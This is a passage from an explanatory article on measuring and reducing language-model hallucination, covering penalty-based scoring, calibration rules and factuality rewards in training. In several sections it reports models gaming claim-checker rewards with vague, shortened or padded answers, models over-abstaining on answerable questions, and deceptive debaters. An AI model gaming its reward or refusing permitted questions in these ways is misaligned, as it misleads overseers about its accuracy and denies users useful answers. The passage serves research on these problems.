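| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The method lowers every model's score on the usual accuracy rate, but raises every score when the questions state the scoring rule, even if errors carry no penalty. The no-penalty result is less impressive because abstaining is pointless there, so the researchers changed the method to pick the better of the two answers. Much of the improvement also comes from the penalty alone. When errors carried a penalty of 1 that the questions didn't mention, the method raised all four models' scores, including GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.28.

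Stating the rule led the models to abstain more as the threshold rose in all cases but one, but they didn't abstain nearly enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models had negative scores without the method, so they would have done better by never answering.

A model might also abstain more often just because the question mentions abstaining, regardless of the stated threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) proposes a way to separate these effects in open models. It compares questions that state a threshold with questions that state no rule or forbid abstaining, and it treats a line offering "I abstain" as a separate condition.

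### Asking for a probability

A test can also ask the model how confident it is. A *proper scoring rule* gives the best expected score to a forecaster that states its real probability. The best-known example is the *Brier score*, which for one answer is

(c − y)²

where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better.

Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right, but the model states 80%. Its Brier score is 0.04 if the answer is right and 0.64 if it is wrong, so the expected score is

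0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.64 = 0.28

The expected score would have been 0.24 if the model had honestly stated 60%, and 0.40 if it had claimed certainty. In general, misstating the probability adds the square of the gap between the stated and real figures to the expected score, which is 0.2² = 0.04 for the probability the model actually stated. Pretraining's cross-entropy loss is also a proper scoring rule, which is one reason pretrained models can be well calibrated.

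The Brier score is closely related to the threshold rule. Take the version that gives 1 − t for a right answer and −t for a wrong one, and let a model with confidence c answer whenever t is below c. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, it earns c − c²/2 if it is right and −c²/2 if it is wrong. This equals

(y − Brier score)/2

A test that states many confidence thresholds can therefore measure much the same thing as the Brier score without requiring the model to state a probability. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* calls the ability to follow such thresholds *behavioral calibration*. It notes that explicit probabilities can sound unnatural, as in "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th."

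A good score for stated confidence can't replace a penalty for false answers. A model that always gives a wrong answer and states 0% confidence gets a perfect Brier score. Kalai and colleagues make the same criticism of the calibration figure that HLE publishes alongside accuracy. Users who ignore a low-confidence warning would still get the false answer.

### Objections to penalties

Some users would rather have a guess. Someone trying to remember the title of a film loses little from a wrong suggestion and may recognise the right one. Users also rarely say how confident a model should be before it answers, and Kalai and colleagues concede that questions without such a threshold are closer to real use. "I think it was 1987, but check" may serve people better than either an unqualified answer or a refusal, but marking replies only as right, wrong or abstaining doesn't record that kind of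 hedge.

The size of the penalty is also somewhat arbitrary, since making up what an acronym stands for does less harm than making up a lift's weight limit. Suppose a third model answers the same 60 questions correctly and tries 10 more, getting 7 right and 3 wrong. With a penalty of 1 it beats the cautious model by 64 to 60, but with a penalty of 3 it loses by 58 to 60. Stating the threshold makes the marking fair to both models, but someone still has to decide which thresholds count in the final ranking. Publishing the results at several thresholds would let users choose the one that fits their purpose.

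Penalties for wrong answers can also make not answering too attractive. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a 6,000-question test by the company Artificial Analysis that subtracts a point for each error. A model that never answered would have scored 0 and ranked fourth of 36, though every model tested attempted at least 42% of the questions.

But training can also make a model abstain too often. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) reports that a Mistral model abstained on 34.5% of the questions in one test after training with a logarithmic scoring rule. Under that rule, an abstention with 0% confidence received the same score as the highest-scoring wrong answer. The reward for a correct answer has to be large enough to make attempting an answer worthwhile.

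The hardest objection to overcome is commercial, because a developer that makes its model more cautious will fall in an accuracy ranking while its competitors' models keep guessing. SimpleQA already counts wrong answers separately from unanswered questions, but people often report only its accuracy rate. Kalai and colleagues cite Google's launch of Gemini 3 as an example. They therefore want the owners of the main tests to change how they score answers instead of adding more specialised hallucination tests.

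### Which tests had changed by late 2026?

Anthropic reported a net score in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, with 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. AA-Omniscience uses the same penalty and tells models that it is better to abstain than to be wrong, although this is vaguer than a stated threshold. Its net score is

100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

The table combines results from Jackson and colleagues with later rankings that Artificial Analysis published in April 2026 and updated in September. The November figures come from *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from which Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy.

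| Date | Highest accuracy | Highest net score |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Grok 4 and GPT-5, 39% | Claude 4.1 Opus, 4.8 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5, 57% | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 33 |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1, 67% | GPT-6 Astra, 44 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1, 68% | Gemini 4 Carbon, 54 |

On all four dates, the model with the highest accuracy did not have the highest net score. Two current systems present the same choice as the guessing and cautious models. The November figures imply that Fable 5.1 got 68% of the questions right and 22% wrong, while Gemini 4 Carbon got about 59% right and 5% wrong. With a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer, Fable would score about 2 and Carbon about 45.

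Artificial Analysis also publishes a *hallucination rate*. It takes the questions a model failed to answer correctly and measures the share on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of a partial answer or an abstention. VentureBeat reported a rate of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro in early 2026, and Gemini 4 Carbon's was 11% by November. The question sets differ, but a fall that large suggests developers can reduce guessing quickly when they try. The rate is a poor target on its own, since the lowest in September was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

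Few leading tests had followed by November 2026. The Intelligence Index, which Artificial Analysis uses to rank models overall, combines nine tests. AA-Omniscience makes up 15% of it, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for a low hallucination rate. In the version that VentureBeat described, accuracy and a low hallucination rate each counted for 6.25%.

The new weights weakened the incentive to abstain. For the cautious model, with 60 right answers and 40 abstentions, answering one more question now adds 0.10 points to the index if the answer is right and subtracts 0.125 if it is wrong. Guessing therefore raises the index on average when the chance of being right is above 56%, down from 71% under the old weights.

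Four of the other eight tests score only the share of attempts that succeed, and those four make up 45% of the index. One of them is HLE-Diamond, a revised version of Humanity's Last Exam, on which "I don't know" still earns nothing. Artificial Analysis also runs a legal test that gives no credit for any task containing a material hallucination, but it leaves this test out of the index.

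## Can accuracy be made a language model's training target?

Penalties for wrong answers influence a model only indirectly if developers apply them after training, to choose between finished models. To train a model for accuracy directly, developers need a standard that defines an acceptable statement, a judge that applies it to many thousands of answers, and a reward that turns each verdict into a number. Even a good standard achieves little if the judge marks true statements as false or the reward makes saying nothing the best policy.

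### Setting a standard

A rule against ever stating a falsehood is too strict, because neither the model nor the judge knows everything that is true. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt et al., 2021) proposes that AI systems should instead avoid *negligent falsehoods*, which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that a contemporary AI system could feasibly have recognised as such. The acceptable risk depends on the setting and on how confidently the system speaks. A chatbot that repeats a wrong date from a normally reliable encyclopedia isn't negligent. A multiplication error by GPT-3 may have been excusable in 2021, but the same error by a model with a calculator would be negligent.

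Evans and colleagues prefer this standard to *honesty*, which requires a system to state only what it believes. A judge can check a statement against the world without working out what, if anything, an AI system believes. An honesty rule also has a loophole. If training rewards both honesty and a particular falsehood, a system can satisfy the rule by coming to believe the falsehood. A company could use the same loophole by giving its spokesperson false information to repeat sincerely.

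A system can meet this standard and still mislead people with true statements, so Evans and colleagues suggest asking it whether a trusted third party would call its earlier statement misleading. A system that never says anything also meets the standard, so developers have to reward useful answers too.

### Who controls the judge?

Evans and colleagues warn that political interests could capture the bodies that judge AI statements and use them for censorship or propaganda. Even well-meaning judges could lock in today's mistakes. They therefore want rules that target egregious untruths, leave systems free to propose unconventional views, and don't tie judges closely to precedent.

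They were writing mainly about public institutions, but training a model for accuracy also requires someone or something to judge which answers are accurate. If a developer scores answers against Wikipedia, whoever controls a Wikipedia page can influence what the model learns. A public body would issue a ruling that people could dispute, whereas users of a trained model see only its answers and can't tell which sources shaped them.

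### How a claim-checker works

Human judges are too slow for this work. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) cites a project in which professional fact-checkers needed about nine minutes for one short biography, and 505 biographies cost about $2,000. The paper instead uses FactScore, an automatic *claim-checker*. A language model splits a text into single claims, such as "Yo-Yo Ma was born in 1951" and "Yo-Yo Ma was born in Paris". A smaller model then checks whether Wikipedia supports each claim, and the text's score is the share of claims that are supported.

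Tian and colleagues had a model write ten biographies of each of 296 well-known people, which gives up to 45 pairs per person. In each pair, they marked the biography with the higher score as preferred, then trained on the pairs with direct preference optimisation. They did the same for questions about 150 medical conditions. The table shows the average number of true and false claims per answer for versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, tested on people and conditions not used in training.

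| Version | Biographies, true | Biographies, false | Medical, true | Medical, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on example answers | 12.2 | 5.2 | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| Same, then on checked pairs | 17.1 | 2.0 | 12.5 | 3.5 |
| Meta's chat version | 19.0 | 6.4 | 9.6 | 5.5 |
| Same, then on checked pairs | 19.9 | 4.1 | 9.4 | 5.3 |

The abstract reports a 58% lower error rate in biographies, but this compares the models in the second and third rows, whose training differed from the start. When Tian and colleagues trained the chat version itself, its error rate fell by about 33% in biographies and 13% in medical answers.

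Paid reviewers also checked answers from an older Llama model, in case it had learned to score well on FactScore without becoming more accurate. In biographies, the share of true claims rose by 26 points according to the reviewers and 25 according to FactScore. In medical answers, it rose by 18 points according to the reviewers and 27 according to FactScore. Accuracy improved in both cases, but FactScore overestimated the gain in medicine. The trained models also wrote less naturally, and some biographies listed correct facts out of chronological order.

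### Pleasing the checker without helping the reader

Preference pairs like these come from a fixed set of answers. In online reinforcement learning, the model keeps writing new answers and receiving new scores, so training has more opportunities to reinforce flaws that the checker misses. If the score is only the share of claims that are true, an answer with one safe fact earns the same perfect score as an answer with fifty. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) found that a model trained only to raise this share wrote much shorter and less detailed answers.

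Rewarding the number of true claims opens another loophole. When the researchers asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", a model replied that he was an immigration attorney, said details of his work were not readily available, and then listed correct facts about immigration law. A model could also make its claims vaguer. "Born in the twentieth century" is less likely to be false than "born in 1951", but a checker that counts claims may give both the same credit.

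Chen, Kulikov and colleagues therefore combined three terms:

reward = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μB

T is the number of claims in the answer, and F is the number that the checker finds to be true. B is 1 if a language model judges the answer better than a reference answer, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and overall quality count, respectively.

Suppose one answer makes 10 claims, all true, and another makes 50, of which 40 are true. If neither beats the reference answer, the first scores 0.91 + 2.40λ and the second 0.78 + 3.71λ, where λ is the weight on detail. The longer answer scores higher once λ exceeds about 0.095, despite its ten false claims. Checking whether claims are true can't determine how many errors a reader should accept for more detail, so whoever chooses λ has to decide that.

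On six tests of long answers, the trained model's share of unsupported claims was on average 23.1 percentage points lower than the original model's. It also made 23% more true claims, and a language model preferred its answers slightly more than half the time. The researchers checked the claims with VeriScore, the claim-checker on which they had based the reward. They used a faster version for training and the original for testing, but a blind spot in the method would affect both.

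*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also guards against these loopholes by adding a score for general quality and a penalty for excessive length to its factual reward, which checks answers against a list of facts prepared in advance. The length penalty discourages padding, whereas the detail term in the other formula encourages longer answers, so neither is safe to add in every case.

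### All or nothing

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) tried to close the loopholes with a simpler reward. A program retrieves passages from web pages saved for each question, and a language model looks for contradictions between the passages and the whole answer. The reward is 1 if it finds none and 0 if it finds any, so an answer with one false claim among fifty gets the same reward as an answer that is entirely false.

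Under this rule, "I don't know" earns as much as a correct answer. A KL penalty keeps the model from always abstaining, because in the best trained model under that penalty, answers with equal rewards keep their original proportions to each other. For example, if a model answered a question correctly 30% of the time, wrongly 60% of the time, and with "I don't know" 10% of the time, and training eliminated the wrong answers, it would be right 75% of the time and abstain 25% of the time. On a question it had answered wrongly 95% of the time and never correctly, it would always abstain. But if it had never abstained before training, there would be no abstentions for training to make more common.

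An all-or-nothing reward still encourages models to say less when answers are long. If each claim independently has a 98% chance of being true, an answer with 50 claims has a 36% chance of containing no errors, compared with 90% for an answer with 5 claims. Yet Chen, Asai and colleagues found that after training, models made nearly as many true claims as before and far fewer false ones. The KL penalty probably contributed to this result.

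In the main comparison, which used Qwen3-8B, the all-or-nothing reward reduced the share of false claims in long answers from 76.2% to 45.8%. A reward based on the share of true claims reduced it to 51.7%, and training on preference pairs reduced it to 66.9%. Scores on a test of general helpfulness fell by 1.4% under the all-or-nothing reward and by 22.8% under the reward based on the share of true claims. On two tests with short answers, the all-or-nothing reward reduced the average share of wrong answers from 60.6% to 27.6%, mostly because the model abstained more.

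The researchers stopped training if performance on any of their general tests dropped by more than 10%, so the stability they report on those tests is partly a result of that rule. The judge used in training checked only for contradictions, so a model could invent a detail that the retrieved passages didn't mention and still earn the full reward. The final evaluation was stricter. It checked whether retrieved evidence supported each claim, which makes the improvement more convincing.

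### What happens when only right answers count

Mathematics and code avoid many of these problems because developers can check the results automatically. But the usual reward is 1 for a correct result and 0 for anything else, so it encourages guessing, as an accuracy rate does.

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four small models in this way on about 40,000 mathematics problems. They tested the models on questions with no answer, such as word problems missing essential information, and told them to reply "I don't know" if necessary. All four did so less often after training. On one set of word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained 30% of the time before training and 8% afterwards.

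The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and rewarded the model for abstaining on those. The table compares Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after ordinary training and after training on this mixture.

| Test | Ordinary training | With 10% unanswerable problems |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable word problems, abstained | 8% | 85% |
| Unanswerable factual questions, abstained | 9% | 99% |
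| School mathematics (GSM8K), correct | 90% | 85% |
| Competition mathematics (AMC 2023), correct | 57% | 50% |

A smaller model barely changed with 10% unanswerable problems and needed 30%. A program had created these problems by editing ordinary ones, and about 13% of the edits had failed in a sample that Shi and colleagues checked by hand.

The 99% figure is less reassuring than it looks because the factual questions in that test had no answers (one asked where all aliens are located), and the answerable tests covered only mathematics. A model that refused every factual question would have got full marks on the factual test without losing any on the mathematics. A model also earns no reward for abstaining on an answerable problem, even if it doesn't know how to solve it, so the training teaches it to recognize when information is missing rather than when it doesn't know the answer.

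Larger models may have a similar problem. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found that the share of unsupported claims in long answers was 10 percentage points higher for DeepSeek-R1 than for DeepSeek-V3, and 13 percentage points higher for the reasoning model QwQ-32B than for Qwen-2.5-32B. They suspect that training on mathematics and code is the cause, but the models in each pair differ in other ways too.

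Rewarding only right answers doesn't always increase errors. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a small Llama model on factual questions with a reward that scored abstentions the same as wrong answers. When the model had retrieved documents to read, its share of wrong answers fell from 54.1% to 47.7% because it learned to use the documents better, even though it almost completely stopped abstaining. Without documents, wrong answers rose from 53.1% to 63.3%. The loss of abstention is the more consistent effect, and whether errors increase depends on how many of the model's new attempts are right.

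Developers can also check how a model reaches its answer. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) splits the reasoning into sentences, checks whether the evidence supports each one, and adds the result to the reward for a correct answer. This discourages false steps that happen to lead to the right answer, but it requires evidence for every step.

### Sparing abstention

Wei and colleagues' main method gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering is worthwhile when the chance of being right is above 50%.

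The training method samples several answers to each question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If a model gives one right answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions, the average reward is −0.5, so the abstentions are above average and become more common. With five right answers, one wrong one and two abstentions, the average is +0.5, so the abstentions become less common. Training therefore doesn't need a separate estimate of the model's confidence, because the mix of answers in each group provides one.

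Wei and colleagues trained on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested on CRAG and three other sets. The table shows average results for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Training | Documents? | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | No | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Only right answers rewarded | No | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Three-way reward | No | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| No further training | Yes | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
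| Only right answers rewarded | Yes | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Three-way reward | Yes | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

When the model was given documents, the three-way reward cut wrong answers by nearly two thirds and also raised accuracy. But its share of right answers was 7.8 points lower than with the reward that ignored abstention, so the model abstained on some questions it could have learned to answer. On CRAG questions that almost no method answered correctly, the model trained with the three-way reward abstained 84.5% of the time and was wrong the other 15.5%.

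Changing the reward for abstaining shifts this balance. With documents, raising the reward from 0 to 0.5 reduced wrong answers on CRAG from 19.4% to 15.8%, but it also reduced right answers from 56.6% to 50.5%. Lowering it from 0 to −0.5 raised wrong answers to 26.9% and right answers by only about one percentage point.

The choice of judge mattered even more. When a simple rule-based program replaced the language model that marked the answers, the trained model abstained on about 96% of CRAG questions and got essentially none right. A rigid program is likely to reject correct answers that are worded unexpectedly, which makes attempting an answer look worse than it is. A judge that is too lenient would instead reward bluffing.

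### Rewarding accurate confidence

A model can also answer every question and state how likely it is to be right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the Brier score from the usual reward:

reward = y − (q − y)²

Here y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the model's stated confidence. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states this honestly, the expected reward is

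p − p(1 − p) = p²

The expected reward increases with p, the probability that the answer is right, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its confidence accurately. The Brier score alone would give a perfect score to a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, whereas this reward gives it zero.

A logarithmic scoring rule, by contrast, can give a model a higher score for a wrong answer than for its best guess. If the best guess has a 50% chance of being correct and the model states 50% confidence, its expected score is 0.5 for correctness minus a penalty of 0.69, or −0.19. An answer certain to be wrong, given with 0% confidence, scores 0. Damani and colleagues prove that the penalty has to be bounded to avoid this.

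They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from some questions so that the model would face real uncertainty. *Calibration error* in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across ten bands of answers, grouped by confidence.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on six other tests | Calibration error |
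|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

With the correctness reward alone, the model answered 63% of questions correctly and had a calibration error of 0.37, the same as if it had always claimed certainty. Adding the Brier term nearly eliminated the calibration error and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. On unfamiliar tests the calibration error was still 0.21, so when the model stated 80% confidence, it could easily be right only 60% of the time.

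A version first trained on 500 written examples of reasoning about uncertainty had the best calibration in mathematics, but its accuracy on other subjects dropped significantly. The researchers suggest that the examples made it forget other skills.

Wei and colleagues object that even a well-calibrated model will make false statements about things it doesn't know if it always answers. Because p² is never below zero, the model never gains reward by abstaining. A developer could fix this outside the model by withholding answers below a confidence threshold, such as 50%. A medical service and a quiz app could then use different thresholds with the same model, whereas a three-way reward builds one threshold into training.

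### How often do commercial models still get facts wrong?

The experiments above mostly used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues also applied their method to Llama-3.3-70B and compared it with two OpenAI models from 2025 on the same four sets of questions. The shares of correct answers and abstentions below are calculated from their published scores.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
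|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 66.7% | 32.7% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 28.3% | 6.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50.7% | 28.6% | 20.7% |
| Same, with three-way reward | 50.9% | 21.0% | 28.1% |

Training reduced the Llama model's wrong answers by about a quarter without reducing its correct ones. The trained model made fewer errors than GPT-5, but GPT-5 answered many more questions correctly and had the higher net score, 36.8 to 29.9. Someone who can easily check an answer might reasonably prefer GPT-5.

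Newer commercial models can combine high accuracy with frequent abstention, as Gemini 4 Carbon did when it got only about 5% of Artificial Analysis's questions wrong. That result doesn't establish how Google achieved this or whether a truth reward was responsible.

Giving a model access to documents does not always reduce its wrong answers. Before any further training, access reduced wrong answers from 61.4% to 46.5% for Qwen2.5-7B but left them almost unchanged for Llama-3.1-8B, where it mainly led the model to answer questions on which it had previously abstained. Documents can be irrelevant or wrong, and a model that answers whenever it retrieves text will repeat their errors. When an error rate is reported for a commercial system, it therefore matters whether search was on or off during the test, and how often the system abstained in each case.

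### Questions without an answer key

All these rewards need a reference answer or a trusted text. A forecast has neither when the model makes it, but the outcome eventually becomes known. A developer could ask the model about events that happened after its training text ends and score the probabilities it states. A single outcome is a noisy measure of a forecast's quality, though. If a model predicts an event with 70% confidence and it doesn't happen, the reward of Damani and colleagues is −0.49, although the forecast may have been the best anyone could have made. A developer can distinguish bad judgement from bad luck only by scoring many forecasts. The standard of negligence fits individual forecasts better, because it depends on what a system could have known at the time.

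More outcomes won't settle contested questions. A judge that looks for contradictions would probably find one on some page for any clear statement about abortion or the justice of a war, and the model would then learn to be vague or silent. Developers can instead reward the model for accurately reporting who holds each view and why, which a judge can check. Someone still has to decide which views to include, and a captured judge could do the most harm in that decision. For this reason, Evans and colleagues would limit enforcement to egregious untruths and leave reasonable disagreements alone.

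Tian and colleagues tested a way to score factual claims without a reference text, using the model's own confidence. They turned each claim into a question, sampled 20 answers, and used the share that gave the most common answer as the claim's score. In biographies written by Llama 2, training on these scores reduced the average number of false claims per biography from 5.2 to 2.1 and true claims from 12.2 to 11.3. In medical answers from the older Llama model, false claims rose slightly, from 6.3 to 6.9. Like other rewards for agreement, this one can't correct a mistake that the model makes consistently.

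The hardest case is work that has a right answer people can't check, such as a long proof or a new scientific claim. Evans and colleagues compare human judges of such work to a hunter-gatherer asked whether birds evolved from dinosaurs. Training on these judges' verdicts can make a model's errors harder to catch, as Wen and colleagues found with evaluators who had little time.

One proposal is to give the judges AI help. In *debate*, two AI systems argue for different answers and a person decides between them, in the hope that a false claim is easier to expose than to defend. In *iterated amplification*, a person splits a hard question into parts that AI assistants can answer, and a new model learns to produce the combined result. Either could raise the share of errors that people notice, which determines whether their ratings favour the truth. But a debater with a false answer may be more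 persuasive, and a question may not split into parts that anyone can check.

Evans and colleagues also suggest building systems transparent enough for something like a lie detector, which would compare a system's statements with what it internally represents as true. This could catch a model that presents a proof as sound while internally representing it as flawed, even if no person could follow the proof. But the detector would test only honesty, so a model that had learned an error from its training text and represented it as true would pass.
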